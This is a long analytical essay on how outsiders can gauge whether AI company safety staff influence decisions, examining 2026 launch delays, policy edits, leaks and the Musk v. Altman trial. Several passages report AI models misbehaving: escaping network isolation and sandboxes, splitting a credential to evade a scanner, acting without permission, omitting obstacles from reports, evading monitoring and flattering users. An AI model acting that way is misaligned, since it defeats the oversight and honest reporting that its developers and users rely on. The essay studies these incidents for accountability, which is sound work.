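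Confidentiality is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Dimson and colleagues had the investor's full worldwide records, but they published mostly totals and averages and did not name the investor. An AI company could give researchers the same access on the same terms. The company would be harder to disguise, though, because the investor was one of many large asset managers, while readers could identify the AI company in a few guesses.

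## Delayed launches and policy changes as signs of influence

Outsiders who cannot read a company's files have to judge the influence of its safety staff by visible signs, the most obvious of which is a delayed launch. In August 2026, OpenAI held back work on a model called Astra. It shelved an updated version in September and published stricter safety requirements in November. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks. A persuasive safety team might have brought about any of these decisions, but each has other plausible causes.

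### The Hugging Face breach

The most important rival cause is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese article that draws on OpenAI's reports, the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had meant to isolate the models from one another, but they left messages in a service it used to manage software packages and used the same service to reach the internet. The service failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

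A breach like that gives every executive a reason to slow down, even those whom safety staff have never influenced. A source told the news site Axios that the breach started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about building larger models safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). OpenAI tightened its isolation that summer, and would have done so whether its safety team had asked for it all spring or had never thought of it. The breach is also evidence that earlier influence had fallen short. Either nobody had noticed the weakness, or nobody had persuaded the company to fix it in time.

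### OpenAI's August hold on Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had "critical" cyberattack abilities. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

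OpenAI gave two reasons, the breach and the assessment of Astra, and their timing helps to separate their effects. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company announced its finding about Astra a month later, so the finding probably did not cause that first stoppage. The finding is a much more likely cause of the extra monitoring that OpenAI required for Astra from 7 August.

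OpenAI faced other pressures too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quoted Andrew Freedman, the head of an AI safety non-profit, who argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Several senior safety people had already gone, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. If Freedman is right, staff did influence the decision, but more through the threat of resignations than through memos. The leading companies had also jointly signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Any employee who pressed for it openly was exerting public influence, and quieter colleagues would find it hard to show that they had added anything.

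OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, but that could explain either a delay or an on-time launch of Astra, because investors dislike both security disasters and late products. Government pressure is a more specific explanation. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that earlier in 2026 officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. That request concerned a different model, so it is weak evidence about Astra.

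A shortage of computing power could also have delayed a large training run. To test this, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI used the chips it had set aside for the run. Using them to check its safeguards would support the company's account, while a sudden increase in capacity for paying customers would count against it.

The best evidence of staff influence would be a request from before 5 July for something that OpenAI introduced afterwards. OpenAI says its monitoring used to focus on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which models used tools. A researcher who had asked in May for monitoring of the remaining runs could fairly claim to have shaped the response. The breach would still mostly explain the timing, much as the incident did in the fictional case where either a memo or a letter could then secure the change.

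### Credit for a written gate

Part of the August slowdown did not require anyone to argue for it that month. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical threshold must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI (2025) dates the first version of the framework to December 2023, and Axios reported that most of the document still came from that year. A model can meet the threshold in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the threshold.

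When a model fails a formal gate like this rule, the delay is evidence of influence by whoever wrote the rule and kept it in place, perhaps years earlier. A tester who reported Astra's scores in August did necessary work, but she did not have to convince anyone that such a model needed stronger safeguards. Someone else had already done so, and may since have left the company. An outsider who credits the delay to the people working there at the time could therefore fund or praise the wrong people.

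Keeping a safety rule in place can matter as much as writing it. Suppose that when OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, there was a 40 percent chance that it would have dropped this rule if one employee had not defended it. On the counterfactual measure, she deserves credit for 40 percent of whatever the rule achieved. Nobody outside the company would know, because the rule reads the same whether or not someone fought to keep it.

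Even a formal gate leaves room for persuasion. OpenAI tightened its controls more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, so someone decided to treat uncertainty as a reason to act. Someone also had to choose the tests. Astra scored 100 percent on one that measures how well a model turns known flaws into attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. The Safety Advisory Group can only recommend safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders may reject them.

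The two-week training pause probably depended more on judgement than the restrictions on Astra did. It covered more than Astra, and OpenAI said at the time that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. Quiet persuasion is therefore a better explanation for the pause than for the restrictions, though the breach could also explain both. After July, OpenAI might have restricted a model this good at hacking even if it had never written a gate.

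### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was scrapping the release over safety concerns. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes these concerns as "raised by researchers during internal testing". Press reports come closer to crediting staff in this case than in the other three.

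Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes continued without asking permission. It was also less "lazy" when tasks became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

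The claim to test is that researchers persuaded the executives to cancel a launch that would otherwise have gone ahead. At least three other explanations are possible. A written threshold may have blocked the launch without any persuasion. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid another embarrassment after a summer of security incidents. Or the model may have been too small an improvement to be worth releasing.

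The claim has to pass several hoop tests. There must have been a planned launch to cancel, and the reports of an October date suggest there was. The researchers must have raised their concerns before the executives decided. The press reports imply that they did but give no dates for either, so the claim passes this test only if the reporters had the order right.

The claim also requires that the concerns were about GPT-6.1 Astra. On 20 September, another OpenAI model exploited a network flaw during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said that model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jain's explanation was about how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved in tests, so the claim meets this condition too. If Jain had cited the network flaw instead, the researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra would have had little to do with the decision.

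It is less certain that OpenAI could otherwise have launched on time. After the network incident, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The pause was still in force when the Journal published its story. An unfinished evaluation could have delayed the launch whatever the researchers thought of the model. But the pause ended early enough for a launch later in October, and an eleven-day pause would not explain why OpenAI abandoned the version. This test doesn't refute the claim, but it would be much more useful with the launch schedule.

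Finally, the executives must have had a choice. Jain's "bar" could be a number in a written rule or a collective judgement, and OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, helps to show which. According to OpenAI's safety summary, quoted in thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it and a smaller model released with it were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short.

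If OpenAI had a fixed rule that no model may report its work less honestly than its predecessor, GPT-6.2 Astra should have failed it. The company may have had a more lenient threshold, or used a different test in September. But the release makes it somewhat more likely that executives weighed the results case by case, which would have given a researcher more opportunity to persuade them.

There is no conclusive public evidence that the researchers influenced the executives. Jain's reasons match the researchers' reported concerns, but they are not distinctive enough to trace to anyone. OpenAI had already tested whether the earlier GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope, so the executives could have taken that standard from those tests.

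The newspaper's wording is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Researchers run the tests, so a reporter might write that they had "raised" concerns even if they had only reported a failing score. Suppose the chance of such wording was 80 percent if the researchers had persuaded the executives and 60 percent if a written threshold had blocked the launch. The likelihood ratio is then 1.3, which raises a probability of 0.50 to only 0.57. The wording is better evidence against the theory that OpenAI was mainly worried about embarrassment. If the chance of such wording was 40 percent under that theory, the likelihood ratio of persuasion to embarrassment is 2.

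A memo with a specific and unusual proposal would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the new model, includes a page headed "Blocker Deception". If a researcher had invented a test by that name and urged executives in early September not to launch any model that failed it, it would be hard to explain the test's later appearance without her influence. To show that she had also changed the launch decision, she would need a record that the executives had seen the ordinary scores and still meant to launch.

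Even then, her achievement might be modest. GPT-6.2 Astra came out two and a half to seven weeks later than GPT-6.1 Astra would have, depending on the planned day in October. According to the same summary, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some kinds of monitoring in some tests. The researcher would have stopped one flawed model and perhaps led OpenAI to build a better one, but nobody has published a comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with the abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra.

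### OpenAI's November requirements

On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI set out its safeguards at three stages: research, internal use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. Employees can propose incidents for public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about what to disclose.

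OpenAI attributes the changes to the Hugging Face breach, but it also had legal and political reasons to publish them. California sued the company the same week over what the attorney general called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it promised independent assessments of its safety controls. And it had released GPT-6.2 Astra the day before, which made reassurance especially useful.

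The lawsuit fails a hoop test as the cause of most of the requirements. OpenAI had already announced stronger isolation and wider monitoring in August. In late September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. The lawsuit might still explain why OpenAI collected the rules into one document that week, or why it worded some of them as it did.

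Safety and security staff must have supplied much of the content, since executives do not usually design systems that halt a model in 35 seconds. But designing a safeguard does not show that staff persuaded the company to adopt it. The company may have told an engineer to build the system after the breach, or she may have proposed it a year earlier and been told it would slow research too much. The finished system would be the same in both cases, so an investigator would need the engineer's original proposal and the reply to tell them apart.

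The disclosure rule is more likely to reflect persuasion. The breach gave OpenAI an obvious reason to cut off internet access, but not to let any employee nominate an incident for publication. California or the White House might have asked for more openness, though perhaps not for this procedure. If a staff member had proposed it in writing before November, that would be fairly good evidence that her argument contributed to the decision.

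The safety reviews are also new checks that a model must pass before release. If OpenAI holds back a model in 2028 because it fails one, people who argued over the wording in 2026 will deserve part of the credit.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. The stated aim was to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard and that no specific incident had caused the delay. Anthropic would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

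Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic had disclosed the delay before the announcement, in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. The company wrote there that it had "recently" decided to postpone pretraining for more than a month. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. Two weeks before the listing, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Both events came after the decision, so neither METR's published report nor the reaction of new shareholders can have caused it.

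This does not rule out every influence connected with those events. METR's researchers had been working inside Anthropic since August and may have shared their impressions before they published. Executives planning a listing may also have worried about theft of their most valuable product. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, perhaps because investors liked the delay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that same day.

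A chip shortage might also have delayed the run. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check that the company was ready to start in November. Tech Trenches believes the run was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is a good reason to believe there was a delay, but it doesn't support any particular explanation for it.

An investigator looking for staff influence could narrow the search by date. In mid-August, Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. By 26 October, it had decided to postpone its next model. These are different decisions, and Anthropic may have been planning the delay all along. But if the company changed its mind, the relevant memos and meetings probably date from those ten weeks.

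The stated purpose of the delay may also indicate who influenced it. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus said the delay was to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei mentioned wanting to improve alignment in an essay five weeks later. A security engineer may therefore be more likely to have influenced the original decision than an alignment researcher, who perhaps only persuaded Amodei to use the extra time for alignment as well. But the lawyers who wrote the prospectus may have mentioned only the reason investors would care about most.

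Amodei's denial that an incident caused the delay, if true, rules out one rival explanation. But Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models broke into three organisations during tests, and OpenAI, Google and Meta had reported similar attacks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists six incidents and cancellations from July to September. A researcher who had asked for the same delay a year earlier might have argued equally well without success.

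### When the policy itself changes

Policy text is easier to follow than launch schedules because companies publish it and readers can compare versions, but a change in the text can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to adopt as its models become more capable. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped a commitment to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

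The edit looks like a defeat for the safety staff. A commitment to pause is most valuable when keeping it would hurt the company, and Anthropic weakened its own while racing against OpenAI. On this reading, the staff wanted a binding rule, but the executives wanted freedom to compete.

But some of the staff may have wanted the change. A person who fears AI catastrophe can believe that a pause by one careful company would only let a careless one take the lead. Karnofsky had reasoned about pauses in a similar way seven months earlier. This shows that someone at Anthropic could support the new wording for safety reasons, though not that he had any part in it. Others may have thought that the company would break the old promise under pressure, and preferred a weaker one that it would keep. Or they may have given up the commitment in exchange for something they valued more, such as regular public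 reports on risk.

One safety researcher could also have wanted the same policy edit that a colleague opposed. An outsider who asks whether "the safety staff" won is assuming that they all wanted the same thing.

A public account by someone who worked on the policy would help, because she would know who proposed the deletion and which alternatives the company considered. Her view of whether the deletion was a success would be less reliable, because staying at the company or leaving it could bias her judgement. What she said about unilateral pauses before anyone proposed the deletion would be better evidence of what she wanted than her later explanation.

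In November, nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic postponed its next training run anyway. Taken alone, the dropped commitment would suggest that safety staff lost influence in 2026, and the delay would suggest that they gained it. If the commitment had still been in force, the people who wrote it might have received the credit for the delay. Because it was not, the people who argued for the delay that autumn have a stronger claim.

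Laws can also change policy text. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework that explains how its safety practices match new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). If a company adds a paragraph because a statute requires it, the credit belongs mainly to legislators and whoever persuaded them. An employee may still have influenced how strictly the company interprets the requirement, but a reader would have to compare the paragraph with the statute to find out.

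### Staff, computing power and money

We might expect a company that takes safety staff seriously to give them more people and equipment. Anthropic announced in November that it was moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. This is a substantial commitment and harder to fake than a statement of principle. But an engineer who protects model weights from theft may do little to address the worries of a researcher who thinks the model itself is dangerous. The number would also be more informative if Anthropic had said how many people it moved to making models more powerful over the same period.

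Staff departures and delays can be conflicting evidence about influence. In August, OpenAI slowed its training just after several senior safety staff had left and, according to the disputed Financial Times report, after it had disbanded its Preparedness team. The departures alone would suggest that safety staff were losing influence there, while the slowdown alone would suggest the opposite. Both inferences might be right if the departures frightened the executives into slowing the training.

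Shares of computing power have a similar problem. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring its models used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). That figure can't be compared directly with the 3 percent that Shlegeris imagined for ten worried employees, because the two have different denominators. If the monitored work used 15 percent of all the company's computing power, monitoring would use 3 percent of the total. And if an engineer did good work and made the monitoring twice as efficient, safety's share of computing power would fall.

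Budget shares are even easier to misread, since a company can raise its "safety" spending by moving ordinary security engineers into the safety department. Getting a specific resource the team asked for, such as enough chips to test every model before release, is better evidence of influence than a total budget that grew along with the whole company.

### False positives and false negatives

An unreleased or restricted model is not always a sign of influence by safety staff. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release an internal model called Model 2, which seemed to be more powerful than its best public one. An outsider could easily have credited the safety staff with holding it back, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quoted the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release. Anyone who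 missed the report that the government had asked for GPT-5.6's restricted launch could have made the same mistake.

False negatives are harder to illustrate. If a researcher talks a manager out of a risky experiment before it is scheduled, outsiders see no delay. Staff can also prevent a delay by finding a problem early. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was far more likely than its predecessor to respect security restrictions, and credits several long-running alignment projects. The people who did that work may have reduced the number of visible delays by sparing the company from having to shelve GPT-6 Astra in September as it shelved the update.

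Counting delayed launches can badly mislead an outsider who is trying to judge safety staff's influence. Suppose that safety staff change 12 important decisions in one year. They change nine of them during early planning, and the other three changes delay launches that the public already expects. The company also delays six launches for other reasons. An outsider who credits the staff with all nine delays is wrong about six of them, and also misses the nine decisions that the staff changed during planning.

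The next year, the staff get better at spotting problems and settle all 12 decisions early. The outsider now sees only the six delays the staff didn't cause. He concludes that their influence has fallen by a third, although they have changed as many decisions as before and caused less disruption.

### If staff are rewarded for visible delays

The mistake becomes more serious once it affects what staff do. Suppose a donor favours the training programme whose graduates have delayed the most launches, or a safety team hopes to impress outside critics. A researcher notices in January that a model due in March needs a better filter against misuse. If she mentions it at once, engineers can fix it in two days. If she waits until the week before launch, the company may have to postpone the release by a month, and she will be credited with a delay. Few people would wait deliberately, but a team with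 these incentives could easily start to neglect early, dull conversations and focus on the final launch review.

Waiting to object would also reduce her influence later. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff did better when product teams consulted them early. A manager who has lost a month to an objection he could have dealt with in January will be slower to invite the safety team to the next planning meeting. Rewarding visible delays would also attract staff to launches that were likely to slip anyway, where it is easy to get credit for the delay.

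Companies could exploit the same measure. An executive who expects a model to be ready in June can announce it for April, then cite safety when postponing it. Outsiders can try to guard against this by giving more weight to delays that put the company at a disadvantage. OpenAI said that its September pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Both statements are plausible, but both companies benefit from being believed.

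Paying safety staff bonuses for on-time launches would be no better. It would give them a reason to raise problems early, but also a reason to keep quiet about any they found late. A researcher who discovers a serious flaw the day before a launch ought to ask for a delay, and she should not have to worry about how the request will look in a count of delays.

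## Records that surface later: leaks, court files and company post-mortems

Outsiders who judged a company by its launches can sometimes check their judgement later, when part of the private record comes out. Companies explain their own mistakes, employees talk to reporters, and courts make people hand over messages and answer questions under oath. These records can be much more detailed than anything public at the time. But somebody chose to release each one, usually for reasons unrelated to measuring the influence of safety staff, and those reasons affect which arguments come to light.

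### A failure that OpenAI explained

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published on 2 May, explains what went wrong.

The automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose not to hold the update back on those impressions alone, and later described this as "the wrong call". Outsiders could not have known in April that testers had raised concerns without changing the decision, because the launch would have looked the same if every tester had liked the update.

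It is harder to say how much the executives should have trusted the testers. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged it, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. A feeling that something is slightly off would fit many kinds of failure. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but it described the testers' doubts only about the one that failed. If the testers had been uneasy about the others too, the executives had some reason to discount their doubts, but if this was the only time, ignoring them was a serious mistake.

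The testers may have achieved more because they lost this argument. After the failure, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the numbers looked good. If the executives had held the update back in April, there would have been no public embarrassment and perhaps no new rule. The promise may also be a source of the "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet in 2026, since one of that model's faults was how it reported its own work. If so, the testers deserve some of the credit for the 2026 decision, though they had lost their own argument 17 months earlier.

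OpenAI's staff gave different explanations for the failure. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, one model designer pointed to the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. The head of model behaviour said the company had not allowed for enough nuance when it used feedback from users. According to the post-mortem, the cause was several training changes that had each looked harmless separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These explanations may all be partly right, but someone who read only the first would have looked for the relevant argument in the wrong place.

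### A pause that nobody outside noticed

Most false negatives stay hidden, but OpenAI revealed one on 20 July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. Some of its staff had been using an unreleased model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model was also unusually persistent in getting around restrictions. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to an internal chat service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to contain it, then posted the results on a public website for code. In another case, it split a security credential into two pieces so a scanner would not recognise it.

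OpenAI stopped internal use of the model, built a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions instead of each action separately, and then restored limited access. OpenAI told the public after the model had been back in use for several weeks. Anyone counting delayed launches would have missed the episode because it didn't involve a launch. The model's public post left a trace, and other people working on the same problem borrowed its method before and after OpenAI took the post down. But the post was about how to train a small language model, so they had little reason to suspect that OpenAI would take the larger model away from its own staff.

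The disclosure should make outsiders more willing to believe that companies sometimes restrain themselves in private. It doesn't show who deserves the credit, because OpenAI didn't name anyone who had asked for the pause. The incidents may have been so alarming that everyone agreed at once, or a researcher may have had to argue with colleagues who didn't want to lose their best help with mathematics.

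It is also the kind of story a company likes to tell. OpenAI used it to argue for iterative deployment, its practice of releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. The post appeared about two weeks after OpenAI began treating the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, when an example of a successful pause was especially welcome. If staff had asked for the same pause and executives had refused, OpenAI would have had much less reason to publish the story.

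Miles Brundage had complained about an earlier company account of this sort. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused OpenAI of rewriting its history in a post that praised iterative deployment. He thought the post subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Brundage had left the company by then and had his own view to defend, but unlike nearly all readers of a company post-mortem, he knew enough about the events to dispute OpenAI's version.

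### The week of testing for GPT-4o

Leaks have the opposite bias, because people who lost an argument have more reason to call a reporter than people who won one. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for the original GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Three people told the newspaper that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. According to the version the Sun Journal reprinted, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

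OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests. But he admitted that the timing was squeezed and that this was not the best way to do it. His admission is more believable than his reassurance, because he had an obvious interest in defending his team's work. Both sides agreed that the tests took one week but disagreed about whether that was long enough, and an outsider could not settle that from the article.

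The same man also described a piece of quiet influence. In April, when he realised time would be short, he talked to the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The company never used this "fallback plan", so nothing about the launch would have revealed it. The critics may not have known about the plan, or may have thought it missed the point.

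The fuller account suggests that safety staff failed to get more time before the launch but did get a contingency plan and a promise of more time in future. A reader who heard only from the three critics would have concluded that safety staff had no influence on the launch. OpenAI was using its preparedness rules on a major launch for the first time, so the episode is better evidence about the company in 2024 than about its tests in 2026.

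### Facebook's documents

Employees sometimes leak documents, which are usually better evidence than recollections. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager who was leaving Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal material and gave them to American authorities and the Wall Street Journal. The newspaper described several items, among them an April 2020 memo by Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive posts. She had proposed that Facebook stop giving extra prominence to posts likely to spread through long chains of resharing. She told colleagues that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to testing the idea but would not adopt it if it significantly reduced the kind of interaction between users that Facebook was trying to increase.

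Stepanov's memo recorded what she had proposed, when, what the decision maker replied and why. She wrote it soon after the meeting, for colleagues who would have noticed a mistake, and she had no reason to expect that the public would read it. Few press reports about AI companies contain all of that. But Haugen copied files to prove her belief that Facebook was putting profit ahead of safety, so she had little reason to look for proposals that the company accepted readily. Her documents are therefore poor evidence of how often Facebook refused proposals, though they are good evidence of this refusal.

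### Group chats and two dozen sources

The leaks of 2026 were mostly about what AI company staff believed. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, the New York Times spoke to a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. One Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's warning in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," according to the reprint in The Irish Times. The reporters, Isaac and Conger, made clear in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that they had seen the chat themselves. The message is therefore good evidence that some staff held these views before Coxon made them respectable, but it gives little indication of how many did, because people who join a group chat about the dangers of AI tend to agree with each other.

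Six of the dozen said that staff were urging executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. The same week, Sam Altman told OpenAI employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and on the Saturday, four days after Coxon's announcement, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. The timing alone doesn't show that the staff persuaded them. Amodei had called for regulation the year before, and employees at several companies had been meeting about the problem since the Hugging Face attack in July. He might have been working on the essay for weeks.

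Two people also told the Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to stop. An executive could therefore find the staff's argument convincing and still refuse on legal advice. A leak that reported only the refusal would make the staff look less persuasive than they were.

The Axios report of 24 November had more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah, they gave two main technical reasons for concern: training by reward can teach models to cheat, and models increasingly hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Colleagues who share chats and internal reports are no more independent of each other than the two Chilean officials were, so the number of sources strengthens the evidence less than it seems to. It still makes it very likely that serious concern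 existed at both companies, but it adds little evidence of what that concern achieved.

The commentator Andrew Curran said attitudes among the people he knew at AI companies began to change in June, as models became more persistent. IBTimes UK pointed out that this was only his personal experience. OpenAI's trouble with its long-horizon model makes his account plausible, but he wrote it four months after OpenAI disclosed that trouble, which may have affected how he remembered June.

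Leaks can also create pressure, which makes later decisions harder to explain. After the Axios story, a member of Congress said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Six days later, Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next training run. The October prospectus had already disclosed that decision, though a reader could reasonably have connected the announcement to the pressure from Congress.

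### What the Musk trial brought out

Courts can obtain evidence that no company would publish and few employees could leak. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor. He sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in spring 2026. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that lawyers questioned OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a journal he had never meant anyone else to read. The other exhibits included a former board member's text messages.

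Murati gave the testimony that came closest to showing quiet influence. She said in a recorded deposition that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked her whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel. If she then used his answer to insist on a review, her intervention was the kind of success that outsiders rarely see. The episode took about two and a half years to become public, and did so only because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest.

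Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* reports that Tasha McCauley, a former board member, told a similar story about a model called GPT-4 Turbo. Her account is weaker confirmation than it appears, because she may have heard the story from Murati. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Murati had taken her doubts about Altman to members of the board.

Musk's lawyer contended that GPT-4 Turbo was released without review, and he asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profits, to assume that it was. Schizer replied that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). His answer was about the duties of boards and doesn't show that the model went unreviewed. Someone who read it in the transcript without the question could mistake it for a finding about the model.

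#### Testimony and earlier accounts

The trial mostly confirmed what the board had said in November 2023, when it fired Altman for not being "consistently candid". Many outsiders had seen the firing as a victory for people worried about safety, and his return a few days later as their defeat. Helen Toner, another former board member, testified that the board had not been mainly worried about the safety of ChatGPT, and described a pattern of problems with honesty. Lopatto (2026) noted that Toner had told part of this story in a podcast in 2024, so hearing it again under oath should add only a little confidence.

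The board's concerns about honesty and safety overlapped. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that, before the firing, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested the model in India without the committee's approval. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led to the firing. At least part of the board's complaint was that it could not rely on what it was told about safety reviews, which is different from complaining that a particular model was dangerous.

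Murati's testimony would change an outsider's judgment more. She had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, which an outsider could easily have mistaken for confidence in him. Under oath, she said that he had undermined her and told different people opposite things, but that she had feared the company would fall apart without him (Khaleej Times, 2026).

Witnesses under oath can still misremember, however. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, reportedly testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that the company would dissolve her team and the superalignment team. But the Washington Post had written in July 2024 that OpenAI had already redistributed the superalignment team. Either Campbell or the reporter in court had confused two events, and the Post article is the better source for the date.

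Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company. A sympathetic interviewer might not have asked for that comparison. Her criticism of OpenAI still stands, but readers now know that she was not comparing it with Musk's company.

#### What the court did not ask

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". When Musk's side called the computer scientist Stuart Russell, she barred him from discussing catastrophe or extinction, according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4*. The trial record therefore has a lot about whether Altman told the truth and very little about whether any safety test was good enough. Evidence that a researcher had talked a product team into another month of testing would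 not have helped Musk. It might have helped OpenAI a little, but the company's lawyers had more pressing things to prove.

### How much to revise an earlier judgement

| Private event | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who chose what came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg's answer to a proposed change | April 2020 | September 2021 | An employee, then reporters |
| Altman's claim about a safety review | 2023 | May 2026 | Lawyers and a judge |
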